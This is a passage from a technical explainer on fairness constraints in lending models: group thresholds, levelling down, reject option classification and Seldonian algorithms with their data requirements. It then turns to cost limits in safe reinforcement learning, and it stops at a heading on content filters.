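Hardt and colleagues prove that their method finds the rule with the lowest loss among all rules that meet the criterion and use only the score and the group. They also prove that if the score equals each applicant's true probability of repaying, given everything the lender knows, no other method can meet the criterion with a lower loss, however it trains its model.

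Real scores fall short of this ideal, so the theorem bounds the resulting loss. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the real and ideal scores' true or false positive rates, in any group and at any threshold. If all errors count equally, the resulting rule's error rate is at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$ higher than that of the best possible rule. For $d = 0.02$, that is at most 5.7 more errors per hundred decisions. A lender cannot measure $d$, because it does not have the ideal score. The guarantee is weak if the score leaves out useful information, as a yes-or-no decision does. The proofs also assume that the lender knows each group's rates exactly, but 1,500 records give only estimates.

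Even an optimal rule can be expensive. Hardt and colleagues applied several criteria to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The table gives each policy's profit as a share of the most the lender could earn.

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
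| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender much more than equal opportunity because the lender has to judge everyone as inaccurately as it judges the group for which the score works worst. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and using their method only when that is no longer possible.

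Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, examine whether real scores are close enough to ideal. They argue that earlier comparisons were biased against thresholds because thresholds had to achieve exact equality while other methods only came close to it, and because the other methods often started from more accurate models.

They corrected the first problem by finding the best thresholds for any tolerance. For the second, they took each model trained with a fairness method and chose the group thresholds that made it most accurate, ignoring fairness. This "unprocessing" shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then selected the model with the most accurate scores, set its group thresholds for each level of tolerance, and compared the results with all the original models.

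Across 11,000 models and 11 test scenarios, mostly built on US census data, separate thresholds matched or beat every other method at every level of equalized odds. The other methods included exponentiated gradient, which took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. However, on three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. A lender might therefore try such methods too, then set thresholds on whichever model predicts best.

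Later evidence mostly supports this, including the census benchmark by Defrance and colleagues. Delaney and colleagues accept that Cruz and Hardt's randomized thresholds outperform methods with a single threshold per group, including their own OxonFair. The evidence does not settle whether the same holds for images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. Their datasets also had at least 49,000 records, and a lender with 200 repayers in group B will estimate its thresholds much less precisely.

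A tolerance also reduces the need for coin tosses. If the lender in the yes-or-no example allows gaps of 0.05, it tosses a coin for only a sixth of group A, and errors rise by 50 instead of 100. Fairlearn added tolerances to ThresholdOptimizer in version 0.13.0, but not for equalized odds, the criterion that needs the most randomization. Cruz and Hardt's package, error-parity, supports tolerances for equalized odds, according to its *Core concepts*.

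### Levelling down

The lender can close its gap in true positive rates by refusing 60 of the creditworthy applicants it now approves in group A, which lowers that group's rate from 0.80 to 0.70. It can instead approve 20 more creditworthy applicants in group B, which raises that group's rate to 0.80. The first change hurts 60 people and helps nobody, but both reduce the equal opportunity difference to 0.

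The first change is an example of levelling down. Philosophers have long used such cases against the view that equality is good in itself, since that view seems to imply that levelling down is better in at least one way. A toolkit chooses between the two changes according to the objective the user has set, not on moral grounds. That objective is often accuracy, which depends on how many errors there are and not on who is affected by them. With that objective, the software will make group A worse off whenever doing so adds fewer errors than making group B better off.

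A limited budget can also cause losses to the better-off group. If the lender has money for exactly 790 loans, it can approve more people in group B only by approving fewer in group A. Moving 15 loans from repayers in A to repayers in B would give both groups a true positive rate of 0.775. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses forced by a limited budget from levelling down added by the fairness method.

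Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods often level down by default. The field defines fairness as a smaller gap between groups, so a method counts as successful even if every group ends up worse off. For example, a hospital could equalise cancer detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it now serves best. Mittelstadt et al. accept that levelling down might sometimes be justifiable, but argue that developers rarely measure or report the information needed to justify it.

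Hardt and colleagues had already defended equal error rates by pointing to the incentive they create. If a lender must judge every group as inaccurately as the one it predicts worst, it loses money and has a reason to collect better data on that group. This is plausible for a lender that can afford the data and expects to profit from it. In the meantime, though, creditworthy applicants are also worse off. In the credit-score study, equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

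Another reply is that people can object to inequality without valuing equality for its own sake. Someone may object to how group B's lower rate arose, for instance because the lender neglected to collect good data on that group, without thinking that refusing 60 people in group A makes anything better. This reply defends the moral concern behind the metric, but it doesn't justify accepting a model just because it scores 0.

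Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that a group criterion is not a complete theory of justice, because a decision-maker first needs an account of what each person should receive. In their view, real systems always depart from that ideal, and a group criterion tests only whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups. In their example, a bank clerk who grants loans by coin toss treats the groups alike but makes poor decisions, because the toss ignores everything about the applicants. A lender that also tested how far its decisions depart from the ideal would notice that refusing 60 good applicants in group A passes the group test but takes more people further from what they should receive.

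### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with a minimum for every group, which they call a minimum rate constraint. The lender might require a true positive rate of at least 0.80 in every group. Group A already meets this, and group B meets it once the lender approves 20 more applicants who would repay. Software that sets thresholds separately and maximises accuracy would not refuse people in A to meet the constraint, because doing so would not raise B's rate.

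OxonFair supports such floors directly. If no thresholds meet the floor, it returns the ones that come closest, so the user still has to check the result.

A floor on one rate can make another worse. To approve 20 more people in group B who would repay, the lender must lower its threshold, and it will also approve some who default. If a default harms a borrower half as much as a repaid loan helps one, group B as a whole gains as long as fewer than 40 of the extra borrowers default. The lender also has to justify the floor it picks. A floor of 0.70 is already met, so it would leave the gap between the groups in place.

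A lender that cares about the gap can combine both ideas. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equal benefits while leaving no group worse off than it would be without a fairness rule. Sometimes no model can meet both requirements. In the yes-or-no example, the lender cannot give group B group A's error rates, so it can reach equalized odds only by making group A worse off. To avoid that, it would have to accept a gap or find a better model.

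Oracle changed its toolkit, Guardian AI, in response to the same problem. According to the *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0, from April 2024, its bias mitigation now avoids solutions that make outcomes worse for one or more groups to reach parity (leveling down). Fairlearn still offers exact equality, but its user guide warns that randomized thresholds level down.

### Reject option classification

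Reject option classification, a method in AIF360, changes only decisions whose scores fall in a band around the threshold, where the model is least certain. Within that band, it approves everyone in the group that the user has labelled unprivileged and refuses everyone in the privileged group.

With a threshold of 0.50 and a band from 0.45 to 0.55, an applicant in group B who scores 0.47 gets a loan, and one in group A who scores 0.53 is refused. This amounts to a threshold of 0.45 for B and 0.55 for A, without randomization. The method changes these decisions first because each change reduces accuracy only slightly. If the scores are accurate, 47% of applicants who score 0.47 will repay, so approving them is wrong 53% of the time, compared with 47% for refusing them.

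The method can also level down, because a band centred on the old threshold refuses more people in group A as well as approving more in group B. A band from 0.40 to 0.50 would leave group A's threshold at 0.50. By default, the software tries 100 centres and 50 widths for the band, so the user should check where group A's threshold ended up.

AIF360 lets the user control the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates or the average odds difference. The average odds difference is a poor choice for this lender because it is already 0, so the software would have nothing to correct.

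### Using group membership in the decision

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer needs every new applicant's group to apply the right threshold. When that information is missing, OxonFair can train a second model to predict the group from the applicant's other data and set a threshold for each predicted group. It chooses those thresholds so that the fairness criterion holds for the true groups in the validation data. Some applicants will still get the wrong threshold because the second model misclassified them.

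Separate thresholds also risk a legal challenge. Two applicants with the same score of 0.47 get different decisions only because they belong to different groups. Fairlearn's maintainers caution that one might argue this is disparate treatment under US anti-discrimination law, or direct discrimination under EU law, where those laws apply. Both terms refer to treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A lender that guesses applicants' groups instead of asking for them does not obviously avoid this objection, since it still treats people according to the group it assigns them.

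Defenders of group thresholds can reply that a single threshold may already treat groups differently, because the score can contain hidden information about group membership. Hardt and colleagues show why data alone cannot settle this dispute. They describe two situations:

- The score combines an applicant's financial record with a clue to their group, such as the language they speak at home. The record alone would satisfy equalized odds, so group thresholds remove the effect of the clue.
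- The score is simply the applicant's wealth, which determines their chance of repaying and differs between the groups. Group thresholds then add a correction for race to a score that never used it.

Many people would see the first correction as removing discrimination and the second as introducing it, or at least as a form of affirmative action. But Hardt and colleagues construct a numerical example of each in which the scores, groups and outcomes have the same statistics, so any metric calculated from those three things gives the same result in both. A lender that wants to defend its thresholds therefore needs to explain which features its score uses and why they predict repayment.

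## Requiring a constraint to hold with a stated probability

A lender that retrains its model or sets group thresholds still does not know whether the gap between groups will stay within the tolerance for new applicants. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed algorithms that return a model only if it passes a statistical test on data not used in training. The user sets the acceptable probability of returning a model that violates the constraint. The researchers called these algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*.

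### What the probability refers to

The user supplies a constraint function $g$, which must come out at zero or less, and a failure probability $\delta$. If $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is the model that algorithm $a$ returns, the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $g$ describes the whole population that the data come from, so for demographic parity it uses the true gap in selection rates.

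Only the data are random, so a $\delta$ of 0.05 means that if the lender could collect many datasets of the same kind and run the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return a model that breaks the constraint. It does not mean that a particular model has a 95% chance of meeting the constraint, because a finished model either meets it or doesn't.

Runs that return no model count as successes. Suppose the algorithm returns a model in only 10 of 100 runs, and five of those models break the constraint. The guarantee holds, but half the models the lender could have deployed are unacceptable. This is a worst case, but it shows that $\delta$ is hard to interpret without knowing how often the algorithm returns a model.

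The user has an easier number to choose here than with the penalty methods described earlier. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data on job applicants, where the average prediction error may differ between two groups by at most 0.1. A penalty method needs a weight of about 4.9 to meet that limit, and they could find this weight only by using far more data than a real user would have. The limit of 0.1 is in the same units as the predictions, so a user can choose it before seeing any data.

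### From data to a model or no model

The toolkit and most of the 2019 algorithms work in four steps:

1. The software splits the records into two parts. The 2019 regression algorithm kept 80% for testing, and the toolkit's loan tutorial keeps 60%.
2. It searches the first part for a candidate, which is the best-performing model that it expects to pass the test.
3. It runs the candidate on the second part and calculates an upper bound on $g$ that allows for sampling error.
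4. If the upper bound is zero or less for every constraint, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns the message "No Solution Found".

The search has to leave some room for error, because a model that only just meets the limit on the first part will probably fail the test on the second. The 2019 regression algorithms therefore doubled the test's predicted margin of error during the search.

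The guarantee comes entirely from the test. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* points out that the search can use any method that has no access to the test data. Thomas and colleagues suggest that Fairlearn's reductions method could be one component. A lender that buys a finished model could run only the test, using its own records. The test uses separate data, so it also catches models that meet a criterion only on records they have memorised.

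In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C*, the user requests a model whose mean squared error is between 1.25 and 2.0, with a $\delta$ of 0.1 for each limit. On 1,000 artificial records, the software returns a model with an error of about 1.61 on the test data. The upper bounds on the two constraint functions are −0.24 and −0.27. Without the allowance for sampling error they would be −0.36 and −0.39, so the allowance reduces the margin on each side by about 0.12.

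### Writing a constraint

Users write constraints as short lines of text. A demographic parity constraint for the lender is

`abs((PR | [A]) - (PR | [B])) <= 0.05`

where PR is the selection rate and the part after the vertical bar restricts it to one group. A safety constraint can look like this:

`FPR <= 0.25`

The constraint allows the lender to approve at most a quarter of the applicants who would not repay. The present model approves 170 of the 700 such applicants in the records, or 24%. This is within the limit, but so close to it that the model would fail a test that allows for sampling error.

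According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, a constraint can combine such rates and constants using the four arithmetic operations and the functions min, max, abs and exp. Listing two attributes after the bar selects people who have both, so a user can set a limit for women of one race. For systems that learn a policy for a series of decisions, such as insulin doses, a constraint can include the new policy's average score.

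Each constraint has its own $\delta$ and a separate guarantee. If the lender sets $\delta$ to 0.05 for both constraints above, the chance of getting a model that breaks at least one of them can be as high as 0.10. To limit that chance with a single $\delta$, the lender can combine the two constraints into one using max, which requires the larger of the two violations to be zero or less.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation* lists ready-made constraints for disparate impact (a limit on the ratio of selection rates), demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive equality. Predictive equality means equal false positive rates and is different from predictive parity. The toolkit's tutorials measure equalized odds by adding the gaps in the two error rates, which gives 0.20 for the lender. Fairlearn's metric takes the larger gap, 0.10, so with a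 tolerance of 0.15 the model would fail in the Seldonian Toolkit and pass in Fairlearn.

### How much data the test needs

One way to calculate the upper bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. It works for any independent values within a known range, whatever their distribution. For a rate $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ people, the true rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta'$, no higher than

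$$\hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

Subtracting the same margin from $\hat{p}$ gives a lower bound. Either group could have the higher selection rate, so the test needs both bounds for both groups. If the lender divides a $\delta$ of 0.05 equally among these four one-sided bounds, each gets 0.0125.

UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, explains how to combine such bounds. The highest plausible gap is one group's upper bound minus the other's lower bound. With $n$ held-out records in each group, the upper bound on the gap is therefore

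$$\text{observed gap} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If the observed gap is zero, the square root must be at most 0.025 to certify that the true gap is at most 0.05. Since $\ln 80$ is about 4.38, $n$ must be at least 4.38 ÷ (2 × 0.025²), or about 3,500 records per group. With 400 records per group, the bound on the true gap is about 0.15. The table shows how the requirement changes.

| Observed gap | Tolerance | Failure probability | Held-out records needed per group |
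|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 390 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3,500 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 6,600 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 21,900 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 87,600 |

Reducing the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% takes slightly less than twice as much data. Halving the room between the observed gap and the tolerance takes four times as many records. Even so, the number of records in the last row is far below the almost four million applicants that the reductions theorem required for a similar margin, because the test checks only one finished model.

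The lender's model fails at a tolerance of 0.15, although its measured gap is only 0.10. Even if all 1,500 applicants were held-out data, the margins would be 0.047 for group A and 0.066 for group B. Adding both to the measured gap gives an upper bound of 0.21, well above the tolerance.

Equal opportunity requires even more applicants, because only those who would repay count towards $n$. Group B's repayment rate is 40%, so the lender needs about 8,800 held-out applicants from that group to have 3,500 repayers.

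### Why the toolkit is "quasi-Seldonian"

Hoeffding's inequality is costly because it assumes the worst about how much the data vary. Student's t-test uses the variation in the sample instead. Its upper bound is

$$\hat{p} + t\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the sample's standard deviation and $t$ depends on $\delta'$ and $n$. If the lender approves about half of each group, certifying a gap of 0.05 now takes about 2,000 held-out records per group instead of 3,500. If it approves only 10%, individual decisions vary less and about 730 are enough.

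This bound is approximate because it treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples but can be badly wrong for rare events. Suppose a model selects 1% of a group and the test data include 80 members of that group. In about 45% of such samples, the model selects nobody. The sample standard deviation is then zero, so the t-test gives an upper bound of 0%. Hoeffding's upper bound for the same sample is about 17%.

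Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions of this kind. They defend the compromise by noting that medical researchers routinely rely on t-tests, even in high-risk work. Such assumptions can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. On their artificial job-applicant data, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 records to return a model in more than half of runs, while the t-test version needed about 10,000 and still broke the constraint in fewer than 5% of runs.

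According to Tutorial E, the Seldonian Toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms. This still appears to be true in 2026. The toolkit's *Coming soon* page still lists Hoeffding's inequality, which it describes as necessary for true Seldonian algorithms, among the features planned for spring 2023. The page may be out of date, so a lender that needs the exact guarantee should check the version it installs or calculate the bound itself. Hoag and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they describe the toolkit as "provably guaranteeing" the user's requirements, because with a t-test the failure probability is only approximately $\delta$.

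### The experiment on student grades

Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict grade averages in the first three semesters of university from scores on nine entrance exams. They required the average prediction errors for women and men to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with a $\delta$ of 0.05. The table shows the measured differences. A negative number means the predictions were too low for women relative to men.

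| Method | Average error for women minus average error for men |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty, weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty, weight 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, weight 1 | 0.01 |

The constrained models were slightly less accurate overall. A well-chosen penalty did almost as well on fairness, but a penalty weight of 0.1 had hardly any effect.

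These results show that the method can find a suitable model on real data, but they don't test the failure probability, because the 43,303 training sets were almost identical. The researchers predicted each student's grades with a model trained on all the other students.

A second experiment tested this more directly by training models to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under each of five fairness definitions. For every definition and dataset size, the researchers drew 250 random training sets and checked the resulting models on other students. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian models broke the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Models from Fairlearn and another fairness method, Fairness Constraints, often broke it when trained on small datasets, even for definitions those methods were designed to enforce. With little data, though, the Seldonian methods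 often returned no model, and some of the models they did return were less accurate.

The comparison puts Fairlearn at some disadvantage. The version the researchers used could enforce only two of the five definitions, so they used equalized odds in place of the other three. For those three, one of the three tolerances they tried was 1.0, which allows any gap. Fairlearn also returned a model every time, while the Seldonian methods could return none. A more informative comparison would put Fairlearn's models through the same held-out test and measure how often each method produces a model that passes.

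### The experiment on insulin doses

The same framework can limit physical harm. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. A bolus calculator is a formula that recommends a dose from the person's current blood sugar and the carbohydrates in the meal, using two settings that have to suit the individual. Thomas and colleagues assumed a doctor had proposed a range for each setting, and used an algorithm to choose a narrower range from 27 options. The goal was to keep blood sugar near the target, with the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent than under the doctor's ranges, again with a $\delta$ of 0.05.

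They ran this on a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each simulated day used settings drawn at random from the doctor's ranges, and the algorithm estimated how each option would perform by reweighting the results of past days. With only 27 options, it could test them all without splitting the data. It divided $\delta$ among the tests so that the failure probability still covered the whole search.

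The baseline was a similar algorithm without the constraint. Its objective already penalised low blood sugar, but with little data it often chose settings that made it more common. The chance of this fell to around 5% after about 75 days of data. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm did not make low blood sugar more common in any of the 200 trials at each amount of data. It sometimes proposed a change after a month, began to do so frequently at about 75 days, and always did after about five months. The baseline also needed about 75 days of data to reduce its risk to around 5%, so the guarantee caused little delay in this case.

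The researchers repeated the experiment on ten simulated adults, with four constraints and 32 trials of each combination, and the failure rate stayed well below 5%. They stress that neither algorithm is ready for patients, because the dosing formula is simple and the simulator leaves out influences such as exercise.

Such an algorithm enforces only the constraints it is given. The new settings often increased the time spent with *high* blood sugar, which the first constraint did not cover. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial for the original patient. This was the right answer, because they checked all 27 options and found that each would either have broken the new constraint or performed worse overall.

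### Later tests of the toolkit

The Seldonian Toolkit's developers have since run similar tests with the released software. *Tutorial D* uses 1,000 German credit records and requires a model to predict high risk for men and women at similar rates, with the lower rate at least 90% of the higher. The developers trained models on 50 resampled datasets at each of 15 sizes, up to the full 1,000 records. The quasi-Seldonian models never broke the constraint, and their performance approached that of ordinary logistic regression as the data increased. But even with all 1,000 records, the software did not always return a model. Logistic regression and Fairlearn returned models with much less data, but those models often broke the constraint.

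Part of the difference could have come from the definitions, since Fairlearn compares each group's rate with the overall rate. The developers therefore rewrote their own constraint in Fairlearn's form, ran the test again and got very similar results.

Tutorial E repeats the grade classification experiment with a newer version of Fairlearn, which was nearly as accurate as possible with almost any amount of data but still broke the constraints, most often the one on the ratio of selection rates. Only the quasi-Seldonian algorithm always met them. The demographic parity limit was 0.2, up from 0.15 in the original experiment, so that constraint was slightly easier to meet. Hoag and colleagues report the same pattern for artificial house prices in two postal areas, where the toolkit needed about 1,000 records to return a model and was less accurate than ordinary regression.

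These results are encouraging but limited. They come from the toolkit's developers, and 50 trials are too few to confirm a 5% failure rate. An algorithm that failed 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of completing 50 independent trials without a failure. In the credit test, the developers also treated the original 1,000 records as the whole population, so the results cannot show how the models would perform on new borrowers.

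### When the software returns no model

A lender still has to decide on its applications when the search returns no model. Thomas and colleagues recommend the framework mainly where an existing system can stay in place, and concede that it may not be viable where some new decision is unavoidable. But if the lender's existing model has a ten-point gap, a failed search leaves that model in use, even if the rejected candidate would probably have halved the gap.

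Small groups make getting no model more likely. If a group has only 50 members in the test data, Hoeffding's margin for its selection rate alone is 21 percentage points, so a constraint that includes the group will often result in no model. If the constraint leaves the group out, the guarantee does not cover its members.

The message also gives no reason. There may be too little data, the constraints may contradict each other, or the search may have stopped too early. Tutorial D advises users to try more iterations or different learning rates, and to suspect the data or the constraints if that doesn't help. This is sensible advice for finding a better candidate, but each attempt is another chance for an unacceptable model to pass by luck. Thomas and colleagues note that if a user runs the algorithm $k$ times, the probability of getting at least one bad model can be as high as $k\delta$, which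 is 50% for ten runs at $\delta = 0.05$.

The lender can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and dividing $\delta$ among them. For ten attempts at 0.005 each, the test in the zero-gap example needs about 5,300 held-out records per group instead of 3,500. Needing more records is a much smaller problem than quietly repeating the test until something passes, which would make the stated probability meaningless.

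### Whether future applicants resemble the sample

Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test assume that the held-out records are independent draws from the population the model will serve. Lenders' data often violate this assumption. If some people apply several times, their records are not independent, and 3,500 records contain less information than the formula assumes. If the lender advertises in a new region, the next applicants come from a different population, and the test does not limit the gap among them. The basic test does not cover changed populations or delayed effects, but researchers have developed Seldonian algorithms for both.

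The choice of criterion also determines what data the lender needs. To test selection rates, the lender can run the model on a sample of applicants and count the approvals. True positive rates also depend on who repays, so the lender usually has to test them on past borrowers. The guarantee then covers people like those borrowers, who may differ from the applicants the lender used to refuse.

### Whether the constraint describes the harm

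Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The rise in high blood sugar is one example. A certified model could also satisfy demographic parity by levelling down. In the German credit test, a classifier that labelled people high or low risk by coin toss never broke the fairness constraint, because it treated men and women alike.

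The lender can rule out such results by adding constraints, such as a minimum true positive rate for every group. Each added constraint makes it harder to find a model that passes, and a lender that wants an overall guarantee has to divide the allowed failure probability among the constraints. The lender therefore has to decide which harms are serious enough to justify collecting the data to test for them.

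## Setting safety limits for learning agents and language models

Some systems take a long series of actions or write free text, so a table of yes-or-no decisions cannot capture all the harm they might do. Libraries for safe reinforcement learning let a user cap the harm that a robot or other agent does while pursuing a goal. Content filters let a developer choose how much harmful text a language model may receive or produce.

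### Rewards, costs and a limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that selects its actions, to collect more reward. This procedure does not stop a robot from knocking over a vase on its shortest route.

Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts harm. The user sets a limit $d$, and the software looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

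$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward in an episode, which is one full run of the task, and $J_C$ is the expected total cost.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can work out the right size of the penalty before training. Fairness penalties have the same problem. Critics of constraints reply that a badly designed cost function can be just as dangerous as a badly designed reward. In response, Ray and colleagues conjecture that keeping prohibitions separate from the reward should make them easier to reuse, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

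The same researchers released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots navigate around obstacles. By default, the cost is 1 for each time step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area, and 0 otherwise. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor from Peking University with more robots and tasks. OmniSafe, from the same university, supplies the training algorithms. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists dozens of them, including some that learn only from past records. A user can start training with three lines of code that name an algorithm and a task. A preset file then supplies every other setting, including the cost limit.

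### How the Lagrangian method enforces the limit

Many of these algorithms use the same idea as Fairlearn's reductions method, which charges a price for breaking a constraint. The agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the software measures the average cost and updates the price. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the rule as

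$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the penalty weight is 1 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.035. If the agent's average cost is 45, the weight rises by 0.035 × 20 to 1.7. If the average then falls to 15, the weight drops by 0.035 × 10 to 1.35, and the agent can take slightly more risk again.

The penalty weight rises only after the agent has broken the limit, so the amount of unsafe behavior tends to swing above and below that limit. OmniSafe's documentation lists this overshoot as a known problem and describes the method as sensitive to the starting weight and the step size. Setting these too high can leave the agent with little reward, while setting them too low can let it break the limit. A common remedy, PID control, also adjusts the weight according to the size of the current violation and how fast unsafe behavior is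 increasing. In experiments with Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues found that PID control led to fewer strongly unsafe episodes during training.

The method does work on average. Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that the Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, exceeded the limit by only 2.6% as much as ordinary PPO did, but it also earned only 24% as much reward. A rival method that solves a constrained problem at every update earned 78% as much reward as ordinary PPO but exceeded the limit by 59% as much.

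### What an average cost hides

The constraint limits the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still have some episodes with very high costs. The table shows three policies, each run for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25.

| Costs in 100 episodes | Average cost | Average of the worst five | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 in every episode | 26 | 26 | No |
| 24 in every episode | 24 | 24 | Yes |
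| 4 in 98 episodes, 1,000 in two | 23.9 | 402 | Yes |

The third policy passes although the robot spends two whole episodes in danger. Updating the penalty for harm can make this kind of policy worse. If the software updates the penalty after every 20 episodes, about two-thirds of the batches will contain no disastrous episode. The average cost in those batches is 4, far below the limit, so the software lowers the penalty.

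Published results show a similar spread. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports an average cost of 21.72 for Lagrangian PPO, with a standard deviation of 32.06, on a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that wide means at least one evaluation cost more than twice the limit of 25. Another algorithm, Lagrangian TRPO, averaged 26.80 with a standard deviation of only 5.64, and earned twice the reward. One of the rules that Ray and colleagues use to compare agents ranks any agent that meets the limit above any that does not. That rule ranks the more erratic PPO agent higher because of a difference in average cost that could easily be due to chance.

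The usual cost function also gives every unsafe step the same weight. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise the expected cost for treating rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode and averaging it across episodes. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard 24 separate times, for one step each, would score 1, and one that stays in the hazard for 24 steps would score 24, though both have the same total cost. This measure still doesn't capture how much damage a single step does, so a user who cares about severity also needs a cost function that records it.

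Other constraints target the bad episodes directly. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some amount. Another constraint limits the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, which would rule out the third policy in the table. OmniSafe also includes algorithms that end an episode once its cost reaches the limit. On one button-pressing task, these agents' costs were exactly 25.00 with no variation, so every evaluation ended by reaching the limit. Stopping is a reasonable safeguard for a warehouse robot, but a car cannot safely stop on a motorway.

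The limit is also a poor guide to harm during training, because it applies to the policy the software is looking for, not the ones it tries along the way. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. A limit of 25 in 1,000 steps corresponds to a rate of 0.025. They trained the simpler robots for 10 million steps, so even if a run kept to this rate throughout, it would include 250,000 unsafe steps. This harms nobody in a simulator, but it rules out training a real robot this way around people.

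Unlike the Seldonian methods, these algorithms come with no stated probability that the limit will hold. A user who needs one has to test the finished policy on new episodes.

### Where the limit of 25 came from

Safety Gym has no cost limit. Ray and colleagues wrote that the system's human designer should choose one. For their own experiments they set $d = 25$ on every task, without giving a reason. This limit lets the robot be unsafe for 2.5% of an episode.

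Later researchers mostly kept the limit of 25. Ji and colleagues used it to compare their algorithms with older versions, and the example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for their companion library SafePO, sets the same value. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 25 the "native cost limit" of the Safety Gymnasium tasks, as though it were part of the environment. *SGPC* (November 2026) still uses 25 as the default for all its tasks, though it also tests limits of 15 and 5.

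There are exceptions. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses 0.025 for one task and 0.02 for another. If those are average costs per step, they equal 25 and 20 over 1,000 steps. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, lets users adjust the limit to make a task harder or easier. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 for the methods it compares. This removes the problem with averages, because non-negative costs can average zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. A limit of 0 suits harms that are unacceptable however rare, but it may leave an agent little that it can safely do.

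Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the choice of safety limit matters. They trained agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks at 25 fixed penalty weights and plotted reward against safety cost. The effect of a given limit varied widely between tasks. When a robot circles inside a boundary, reward falls steeply if the cost limit is set below about 20, but raising the limit above that gains little. For a hopping robot with a speed limit, reward changes fairly little between costs of about 25 and 300, so a user could demand far fewer violations with only a small loss of reward.

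The best algorithm also depended on the limit. On the circling task, a fixed penalty weight earned the most reward at a limit of 10, and PID control did at a limit of 25. On a task of driving to goals, none of the three methods that Spoor and colleagues compared kept its average cost below 25. They recommend testing each task with at least two limits, one that requires giving up a lot of reward to stay safe and one that requires giving up little. Their recommended values range from 5 to 400 and do not include 25.

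These recommendations make comparisons between algorithms fairer, but they don't specify how much harm is acceptable. For a real robot, the user has to decide that first, for example how often it may bump into a shelf or whether it may ever touch a person. The curve then shows how much that choice reduces performance.

### Content filters with fixed categories

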